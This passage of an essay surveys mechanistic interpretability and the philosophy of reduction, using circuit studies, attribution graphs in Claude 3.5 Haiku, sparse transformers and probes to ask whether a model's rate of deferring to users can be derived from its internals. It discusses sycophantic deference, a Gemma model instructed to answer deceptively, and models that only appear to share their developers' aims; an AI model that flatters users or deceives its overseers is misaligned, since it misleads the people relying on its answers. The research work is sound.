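The 87% figure compares two averages, so errors on individual sentences can cancel out, as they can in a derived deference rate. It therefore doesn't show that the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, which left out the heads that push against the right answer and some of the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail. Its average lead was within 0.1 of the whole model's, which is a recovery of 97% by the same formula. Despite this higher score, the smaller circuit was the worse explanation, because it was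 more easily shown to be incomplete than the larger one.

The full circuit had gaps too. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to see whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were picked at random. But the researchers also searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, and found sets that left their leads up to 3.09 apart, most of the original lead of 3.56.

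The explanation also omits the MLPs, the layers that process each token position separately. The researchers left these running in all their main experiments. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer in a side test, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore depends on components whose role nobody had described.

I'd put more weight on the researchers' prediction that repeating Mary as well as John would cause errors if the model relies on detecting the repeated name. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then scored John above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The circuit let them predict that the model would do worse, but not by how much. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences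 without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads did things here that their analysis doesn't cover.

Even on such a narrow task, the score depends on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on indirect objects, rather than 99.3%. The two figures could both be right, because ranking "Mary" first among all possible tokens is harder than ranking it above "John". In the original study, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it sometimes continues with another word.

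### Single answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Three years later, researchers at Anthropic tried to trace circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs from 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active at any one token. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a "replacement model." For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer, and draw the result as an attribution graph. They then remove the weakest parts, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by intervening on Haiku itself.

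Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route doesn't fully explain even this one-word answer.

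"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had started the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" instead. The paper found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

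Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They took their published examples from this quarter, and say that even in these they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about the two papers, Anthropic admits that it doesn't understand how models do most of what they do.

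The replacement model fails to reproduce much of what the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without much confidence. The replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. For Haiku, the features reconstructed the MLPs' output with a normalised error of 21.7%.

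When the researchers study a single prompt, they fill this gap with "error nodes", which contain whatever the features missed. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but the match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Sometimes the features miss too much for the graph to explain the behaviour. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had led Haiku to refuse.

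The method also doesn't explain attention patterns. It takes as given which earlier tokens each head attends to, so it can show what information a head moved but not why. In one test, Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks tokens following "(B)", which doesn't explain how Haiku picked out B as the right answer. This gap makes deference harder to explain, because the sycophancy tests also use multiple-choice questions and the opinion heads work through attention.

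Extending an explanation from one prompt to a whole task is also hard. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which "during" is the next word, and larger replacement models tended to have even narrower features.

Of the tasks they studied, the researchers came closest to explaining addition, where they could check each feature on every pair of numbers in the range they studied. For instance, some features respond to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and promote answers ending in 5. A separate pathway estimates the rough size of the answer. Even here, the researchers had mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples of text.

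Explaining the model's behaviour on a quarter of an evaluation's prompts wouldn't be enough to explain its score. Suppose researchers had satisfying graphs for a quarter of the prompts in a deference test, and that the model deferred on 40% of those. These prompts would contribute 0.25 × 40% = 10 percentage points to the total rate. The other three quarters could contribute anything from 0 to 75 points, so the explained prompts are compatible with any total rate from 10% to 85%. The estimate would be much better if the explained prompts were a random sample, but they are selected for producing readable graphs.

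### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by forcing most of the weights to be zero while training transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to follow.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of at most 0.15 while every other part of the network was held at its average activity. If this is the usual measure of loss, the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. They fixed how well a circuit had to perform and measured its size, whereas Wang and colleagues had started with a circuit and measured how much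 of the model's performance it recovered. Gao and colleagues' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on its task became much worse.

One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy the mark's type to the end of the text.

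Another task is to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages over all the tokens so far instead of counting open brackets. If there are k open brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n, and the model writes two closing brackets if k/n is above some threshold. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.1, a flat list with 1 open bracket in 20 tokens scores 0.05 and gets one closing bracket, while a nested list with 3 in 20 scores 0.15 and gets two. But if the nested list has 40 tokens and still 3 open brackets, its score falls to 0.075 and the model wrongly closes it with one.

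Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists cause this mistake. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long-list attack worked on dense models of similar ability too.

This is close to what someone would need to derive a deference rate. The ratio k/n is much simpler than a full run of the network, and it predicts which prompts the model will get wrong. Someone who had measured the threshold could use the ratio to estimate the error rate on a new set of lists.

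The tasks, however, are tiny. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers don't think anyone could train a frontier model this way.

Researchers have tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and concern only one part of each circuit.

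Some researchers have since tried to explain single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of the dense models in the comparison.

### Reportable concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is mostly about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than any of those above. They looked for the concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. They did not trace a circuit from input to output.

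Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model writes, at that point or later. For layer ℓ they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Without it, the lens would mix up what an activation generally disposes the model to say with what the model happens to be about to say in one place. Multiplying J_ℓ by the current activations, and then applying the model's own last step for turning activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words.

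In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the lens and then, at later layers, "seven".

They also asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was high on the list before the model answered, and when they swapped the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". To see how much of each concept's representation mattered, they split it into a part built from at most 16 of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part contained 6–7% of the variation in the representation. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they also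 prevented the concept from re-entering the first part at later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 14 categories, including countries, animals and languages, so the result explains a narrow task, or perhaps a family of them. The 59% is how often the intervention succeeded, not the share of a score that the mechanism recovers. The experiment also doesn't identify which heads or features write the concept into the activations. The result is closer to the claim that Llama represents the user's opinion than to the circuit of opinion heads.

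Much of the model's behaviour doesn't seem to need the representations that the lens captures. They never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and the model still writes fluently when researchers suppress them. When researchers asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense although "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked when the events took place. A grammar evaluation would count the correct tense as a success, but the lens would not show most of the reason for it.

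### Has the work been worth its cost?

In May 2025, before the studies of sparse models and of Sonnet 4.5, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that mechanistic interpretability had produced almost nothing useful for the money and talent put into it. Their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, lists methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when some of the network's layers were set to random values. In 2021, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset.

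Larger models brought other problems. A DeepMind team spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular way of finding features. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

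Hendrycks and Hiscott also think these failures happen because language models are complex systems. Meteorologists study another complex system, the weather, and don't predict it by following every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so a paragraph explaining its behaviour would have to leave out almost everything, including the edge cases, which matter most for safety. They would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to control the model directly, an approach they call representation engineering. As evidence for working at this level, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers.

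A huge number of parts doesn't rule out a reduction, so the comparison with the weather proves less than it seems to. Physicists derived the gas law from molecules without following any particular molecule, because the averages behave simply even though the individual collisions don't. This doesn't show that a language model's weights have any averages that useful.

The point about edge cases is weaker for the best circuits than it is in general. Two of the clearest successes are predictions of edge cases, the sentences that repeat Mary and the lists that are too long. A researcher who had only the model's high scores on ordinary prompts would have had less reason to try either. But these are small models doing simple tasks, so they provide little evidence about rare failures in a frontier model.

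Two months before the essay, Lindsey and colleagues had defended working from the bottom up. They said a simpler tool, such as a probe, may be enough to test a hypothesis, but someone has to think of the hypothesis first. For example, they had expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes and were surprised to find features for planned words. They also said the work gets much quicker once the replacement model exists, and that a practised researcher can usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two, before further tests, if the graph is readable at all. They see top-down methods as a useful complement.

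Other defences are more modest. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine in *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* that the field was well ahead of where it had been five years earlier. It could still be a long way from useful. Gao and colleagues, writing after the essay, accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusal, which would take less work than trying to understand everything.

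I think Hendrycks and Hiscott still have the stronger argument about how much effort these explanations take. None of these studies derived a score on a broad evaluation, and the most detailed explanations are of the least capable models. The 2026 work on Sonnet 4.5 is somewhat closer to what they recommended, because it studies directions spread across many neurons and doesn't try to trace every step. Its results are also a reason to keep looking inside models, and Hendrycks and Hiscott never proposed that researchers stop doing so.

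Surveys of the field are also cautious. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They doubt that behavioural methods can reliably detect a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, but are also unsure whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to help.

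Some researchers distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete understanding of a model, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks. Readable graphs for a quarter of prompts fall far short of the ambitious goal. They might be enough for a pragmatic one if they cover the behaviour someone wants to change.

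## Does reduction fail when different mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

Each circuit described so far belongs to one model, and its parts can differ in other models. In Llama, a few heads carry most of the information about the user's opinion, while in similar models from Mistral and Google that information is spread across more heads. If two models like these had the same deference rate, it would be unclear what deference in general reduces to.

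If the mechanisms behind deference really differ, this would be a case of multiple realisation, and philosophers would call each mechanism a realiser of deference. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992) complained in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that most of his colleagues thought multiple realisation had refuted the reduction of psychology to neuroscience once and for all. If they were right, deference might not reduce to circuits either.

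### Octopuses and paper money

Hilary Putnam put forward the argument in 1967, against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. If pain is a particular physical state, then every creature that can feel pain must be able to be in that state, and no other creature can be. But mammals, reptiles and octopuses presumably all feel pain, and their nervous systems are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument two premises: every kind of mental state has several kinds of physical realiser, and nothing that has several kinds of physical realiser can be identical to any one of them. It follows that no kind of mental state is identical to a physical kind.

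Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned this into an argument about reduction. His main example was Gresham's law in economics, which holds, roughly, that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Let S → S* stand for a law like this, where events of kind S bring about events of kind S*. On the strict view of reduction that Fodor was attacking, reducing the law to physics takes three more laws:

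1. a bridge law S ↔ P, so that an event is of kind S exactly when it is of some physical kind P;
2. a second bridge law S* ↔ P*;
3. a physical law P → P*.

The bridge laws are the problem. People can exchange money by handing over strings of shell beads, handing over dollar bills or signing cheques, and these events have nothing interesting in common physically. The best physical replacement for P would be a long disjunction, "P₁ or P₂ or P₃" and so on. It would also have to cover every form of money people could invent, because a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

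Fodor denied that a disjunction like this could appear in a law. He thought laws connect natural kinds, and joining two kinds with "or" doesn't usually make a third. For example, it may be a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another law that friction produces heat. It follows that anything that is either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, but we wouldn't call this a law of nature.

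Fodor still accepted that every exchange of money is a physical event. He thought the point of reduction was to find the physical mechanisms that make events follow the higher-level laws, which can succeed even if the mechanism is different each time. Finding these mechanisms can also explain exceptions. If one realiser of S doesn't lead to any realiser of S*, the higher-level law that S leads to S* fails in that case, although no physical law does. For example, if models generally give in to confident users, a description of one model's circuits might show why that model doesn't.

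Fodor's argument is aimed at Nagel's kind of reduction, at least in a strict form. It is compatible with Bickle's experiments, but it conflicts with his claim that the higher-level explanation becomes redundant. If exchanges of money have no physical kind in common, someone who gave up the vocabulary of economics could no longer state Gresham's law.

### Reducing one kind of system at a time

Kim replied that a reduction can be limited to one kind of system. He replaced the general bridge law with a restricted one, which says that a system with physical structure T is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P. Pain might then be one physical state in humans and another in reptiles. David Lewis had made a similar point in 1969 using a lottery. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 sound contradictory, but they are consistent if there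 is one winning number per week.

Scientists already accept reductions that hold for only one kind of system. The kinetic theory reduces the gas law using a bridge law that connects temperature to the average energy of molecules in a gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that temperature is something slightly different in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place, and that even a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules.

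The kinds of system may have to be defined very narrowly. Human brains reorganise after injury and during development, so the realiser of a mental state could differ between two people, or in one person at different times. Kim allowed for this, but a bridge law that held for only one person at one time would hardly be a law. For language models, the equivalent would be a bridge law that held for one version of Llama and had to be replaced after every round of training.

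Kim also thought his opponents had overlooked that their own argument rules out a general science of pain. "Jade" is a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on jadeite are no evidence about nephrite. If the realisers of pain are equally unrelated, studying pain in humans should tell us nothing about pain in octopuses. Fodor answered in 1997 that pain, unlike jade, is a single property, which a creature has because of what one of its states does, whatever that state is made of.

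This disagreement matters for evaluations. Researchers might find, for example, that Llama defers less when it is confident in its original answer. If Kim is right, this finding is evidence about another model only to the extent that the two have similar mechanisms. If Fodor is right, it could be evidence about deferring models in general, though researchers would still have to test a few of them.

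### Are real cases rare?

Other critics doubt that multiple realisation is common. Bickle pointed to CREB, the protein in the mouse experiments. It also helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies and sea slugs, whose brains are very different from a mouse's. He expected such shared mechanisms to be typical, because evolution rarely changes molecules that cells depend on. Kenneth Aizawa replied that the proteins involved differ between species too.

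Lawrence Shapiro questioned what counts as a different realiser. He counted a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one as the same realiser because they pull corks in the same way. With Thomas Polger, he later argued that genuine cases of multiple realisation have to be "differently the same", meaning that they do the same thing in different ways. Two eyes whose light-sensitive cells contain different chemicals don't qualify. On a coarse description they do the same thing in the same way, and on a fine description they do different things, because they respond to different colours of light. Polger and Shapiro (2016) developed these doubts into a book.

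William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made a related complaint in 1999, that philosophers described mental states coarsely, so that humans and octopuses share "pain", but described brains finely, so that any small difference counted as a different brain state. They thought that if both were described in the same amount of detail, many of the cases where different brain states underlie the same mental state would disappear.

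However, brain scans sometimes show different areas active in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it twice. According to the newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carrie Figdor argued in 2010 that some of these cases are real multiple realisation. Experiments seem to be the way to find out how common it is, and they are much easier to run on neural networks than on brains.

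### Predicting from a disjunction

A disjunction may be good enough for prediction even if it isn't a law. Gene Witmer points out that people have good evidence for generalisations about "a good night's sleep", although instances of it needn't have much in common physically. Robert Richardson reread Nagel and found that the derivation needs bridge laws to run in only one direction. It is enough that P₁ and P₂ each guarantee S, so no single physical state has to be present in every case of S.

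That is all a derived deference rate would need. Imagine a test in which 70% of the prompts contain a user's opinion and 30% only ask "Are you sure?", and a model that handles these with two separate mechanisms. If researchers can derive that it defers on 50% of the opinion prompts and 20% of the others, the total is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

The figures are invented, but the derivation would be sound for this model and this test. It wouldn't apply to a model with a third mechanism.

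One-way bridge laws would not have satisfied Kim. He argued that someone who designs a system needs to control both when a state occurs and when it doesn't, and so needs a condition that is necessary and sufficient. A developer who wants a model to stop deferring has the same need, because knowing one mechanism that produces deference is little help if there is another the developer hasn't found.

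### Separately trained networks

The clearest evidence that separately trained networks can use different mechanisms comes from modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task and found that the networks had learned at least two algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. A "Clock" network adds the two angles, which is how most people would do it. A "Pizza" network takes the midpoint between the two positions instead. If the numbers sit at angles α and β on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint is

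cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

The second factor is a direction at half the angle α + β, so the network can recover the sum from it. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. For 12 and 2, the midpoint lies towards 1 o'clock, and twice 1 is also 2.

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which causes a problem when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4, for example, is the centre itself, which has no direction. Pizza networks work around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

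Small differences in a network's design or random starting weights could change which algorithm it learned. This is a very good case of multiple realisation, since the networks had the same task and gave the same answers. If the behaviour is just giving the right answer, the case probably meets Polger and Shapiro's standard too. If the behaviour also includes how strongly the network favours that answer, the two kinds of network differ, because only a Pizza network's preference depends much on how far apart the two numbers are.

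Bechtel and Mundale's complaint could still apply to this case. McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, the networks have the same mechanism under a coarser description, even though their mechanisms differ in detail.

Language models show a similar pattern. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for several simple tasks throughout the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads that did a particular job could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same and was similar across model sizes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a reason not to decide in advance which level an explanation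 belongs to. The stable pattern may be at a higher level than the components that researchers found first. These were small models and simple tasks, though, and a larger model might have more ways of doing something as varied as deferring.

On Nagel's account, connecting deference with particular heads may require a separate bridge law for each model, because models differ. But a bridge law that connects deference with an algorithm could cover many models at once. Patricia Churchland suggested something similar for brains in 1986. If very different brains share a functional property at some level between neurons and psychology, psychology could reduce to a theory at that level, even if the brains differ below that level.

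Bickle's view would be harder to defend for transformers. He expected the variety between brains to give way to shared mechanisms at the molecular level, but in the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, the individual heads changed and the shared pattern was at a higher level. At the lowest level, all transformers multiply and add numbers in much the same way, but they do that for every behaviour, so it can't explain why a model defers. An experiment on Llama's opinion heads can still be a reduction of Llama's deference, but researchers would have to find the heads again for another model, or even a later version of Llama.

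### Backup mechanisms in one network

A single network can also have more than one way to produce a behaviour. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied how Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, recalled facts. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the model's answer and by how much the answer changed when they removed the layer and let the rest of the model respond to the removal.

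Some layers contributed a lot directly to the answer, but removing them changed it only a little because later layers compensated. This typically restored about 70% of the original output. If a layer added 10 points to the right answer's score, removing it might lower the score by only 3. Researchers call this self-repair. It occurred even though the model was trained without randomly switching off parts of it, which encourages a network to develop backups. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda later found that the amount of self-repair after removing attention heads varies from one input to the next.

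McGrath and colleagues discovered the compensation by intervening on the network's parts and measuring the result, and it was only partial. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as some people do, that networks have so many ways of doing the same computation that taking them apart will never yield reliable predictions.

Self-repair also isn't obviously multiple realisation. When the name mover heads in GPT-2 small fail, backup heads take over, but if these copy the right name in the same way as the originals, they are more like Shapiro's aluminium corkscrew than a second mechanism. Zhong and colleagues have a better example, because some of their networks ran several algorithms for modular addition side by side.

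Self-repair is a bigger problem for Bickle than for Nagel. An evaluation tests the intact model, so a backup that does nothing until another part fails has no effect on the score, and Nagel's kind of derivation can leave it out. The derivation must still include any mechanism that is active alongside another. Bickle's method depends on interventions, and a backup can hide the importance of the head being intervened on, as Parker warned about neurons.

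Researchers can sometimes expose a backup by disabling it together with the part it backs up. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Evidently each side could sustain the activity and restore it in the other. A similar experiment on Llama would remove the opinion heads together with any heads that might replace them, though there could be a great many combinations to try.

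### Many explanations of one network

Researchers can also end up with several explanations of a network that works in only one way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They used networks small enough to check a huge number of candidate explanations.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

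They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether both still gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed, matching the network in a total of 159 ways, all with perfect scores.

This is easier to see in a single neuron. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, least active when both are 1, and in between otherwise. If the cutoff between "0" and "1" is an activation of −0.003, the neuron counts as a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1). If the cutoff is 0.321, it counts as a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0). The NAND label ignores the difference between the highest and middle activations, and the NOR label ignores the difference between the middle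 and lowest. Either label works as long as the labels for later neurons fit it.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had a unique circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

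These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They accept that larger models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. Choosing the smallest circuit still left several explanations, and it is difficult to decide which parts belong in a circuit.

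Some of the 85 circuits might be real alternatives within the network, like a layer and its backup. A circuit that computes XOR on its own shows what that part of the network can do, but the whole network may not rely on it. When hundreds of interpretations fit the same circuit, though, one set of neurons is doing one computation, and the evidence can't settle which interpretation is right. This isn't multiple realisation, so it doesn't count against reduction in the way Putnam and Fodor had in mind.

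Nagel's account allows too many derivations. Every explanation that reproduces the network's answers implies the same evaluation score, so deriving the right score can't show which explanation is correct. This is one reason he wanted independent evidence for the theory that does the explaining. The 159 matches are a problem for Bickle because they passed a test based on interventions. He can still claim that changing a certain neuron changes the output, but that result alone doesn't show whether the neuron is a NAND gate or a NOR gate.

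Having more than one possible mechanism may not always matter. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. Researchers could also trust only what the competing explanations share. Hu and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained independently may learn different individual features, while the broader regions of activity that the features cover stay much the same.

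This makes it harder to show that two models have different mechanisms, since researchers might have described one mechanism in two ways. The Clock and Pizza algorithms are different computations, at least at that level of detail, because they differ in when a network using them would be less sure of its answer. Nobody has found a comparable difference between Llama and the models from Mistral and Google, so all three could be using the same algorithm.

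## Which internal parts belong in an explanation?

An explanation of why a model deferred to a user has to leave out nearly all of the model's attention heads, features and weights. Three tests can help in choosing what to keep. Correlation requires that each part mentioned vary with the behaviour. Minimality requires that the explanation include no part that could be removed without losing the behaviour. Proportionality requires that the description of the cause include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no other detail.

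The correlation test comes from statistics, and interpretability researchers rely on it whenever they train a probe. The minimality test comes from the philosophy of explanation and from research on circuits, and the proportionality test comes from a debate about whether mental states can cause anything. Correlation and minimality help researchers decide which parts to include.

### Parts that vary with the behaviour

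A feature that is equally active whether Llama defers or keeps its answer doesn't explain why Llama deferred on the helium question but not on another, even if the model can't work without it. Similarly, fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't.

What counts as varying depends on which sentences are compared. Replacing a head's output with its average over a set of sentences removes the information that differs between them and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages over sentences with three different names. Their test sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over those would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which the indirect-object circuit depends on.

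The test can also miss parts that work together. Suppose a model has two features, each active on a random half of the prompts, and defers whenever exactly one of them is active. It then defers on half of the prompts where the first feature is active and on half of those where it isn't, so that feature has zero correlation with deferring. The same is true of the second. A researcher who checked features one at a time would discard both, even though together they determine whether the model defers.

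Passing the test proves less than one might hope. Take 1,000 answers, in which a model defers 500 times. A certain feature is active in 450 of the 500 deferring answers and in 50 of the 500 others. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the number of answers where both are "yes" times the number where both are "no", minus the product of the two mixed counts, all divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. Here each total is 500, so

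r = (450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / (500 × 500) = 0.8.

This is a very strong correlation. The model defers in 90% of the answers where the feature is active. If the feature were producing the deference in those 450 answers, removing it should leave about 50 deferring answers out of 1,000, or 5%. But suppose the researchers remove it and the rate falls only from 50% to 48%.

This may be because the user's opinion separately changes the model's answer and activates this feature, which might help the model write something polite afterwards. The feature would then be useful for detecting deference but would not explain it well.

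### Decodable information and used information

Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and others, which found that real language models can also encode grammatical properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. In another study from the same year, by Elazar and others, a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor indicator of how much the model's behaviour depended on it. Similarly, researchers can use signals from many parts of the brain's visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of these signals predict how the person will classify it.

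In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of information feature by feature. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. An existing probe could tell from the model's activations whether a statement was true. The researchers split these activations into 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe, and then by how much a small change in it would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False".

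The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance alone would give 0.6. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random features. However, removing these probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did.

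The contrast was weaker when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore seem to have some effect, though less than their place in the probe would suggest. The study covers one model and one probe. Removing the shared features mostly changed answers from "True" to "False", whatever the facts were, so it didn't make the model honest.

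A small effect from a deletion can also mislead. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), small networks learn to track a property of their input, such as how many brackets are open or whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Researchers often test whether a network uses such information by deleting the direction that a probe found and measuring how much worse the network performs. Jiang did this, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the first in every case he checked, so the deletion hadn't removed the information.

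To illustrate his explanation, suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network reads the second copy, performance doesn't change, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network never used y. If the rest of the network reads the first copy, performance collapses even though y is still in the second copy.

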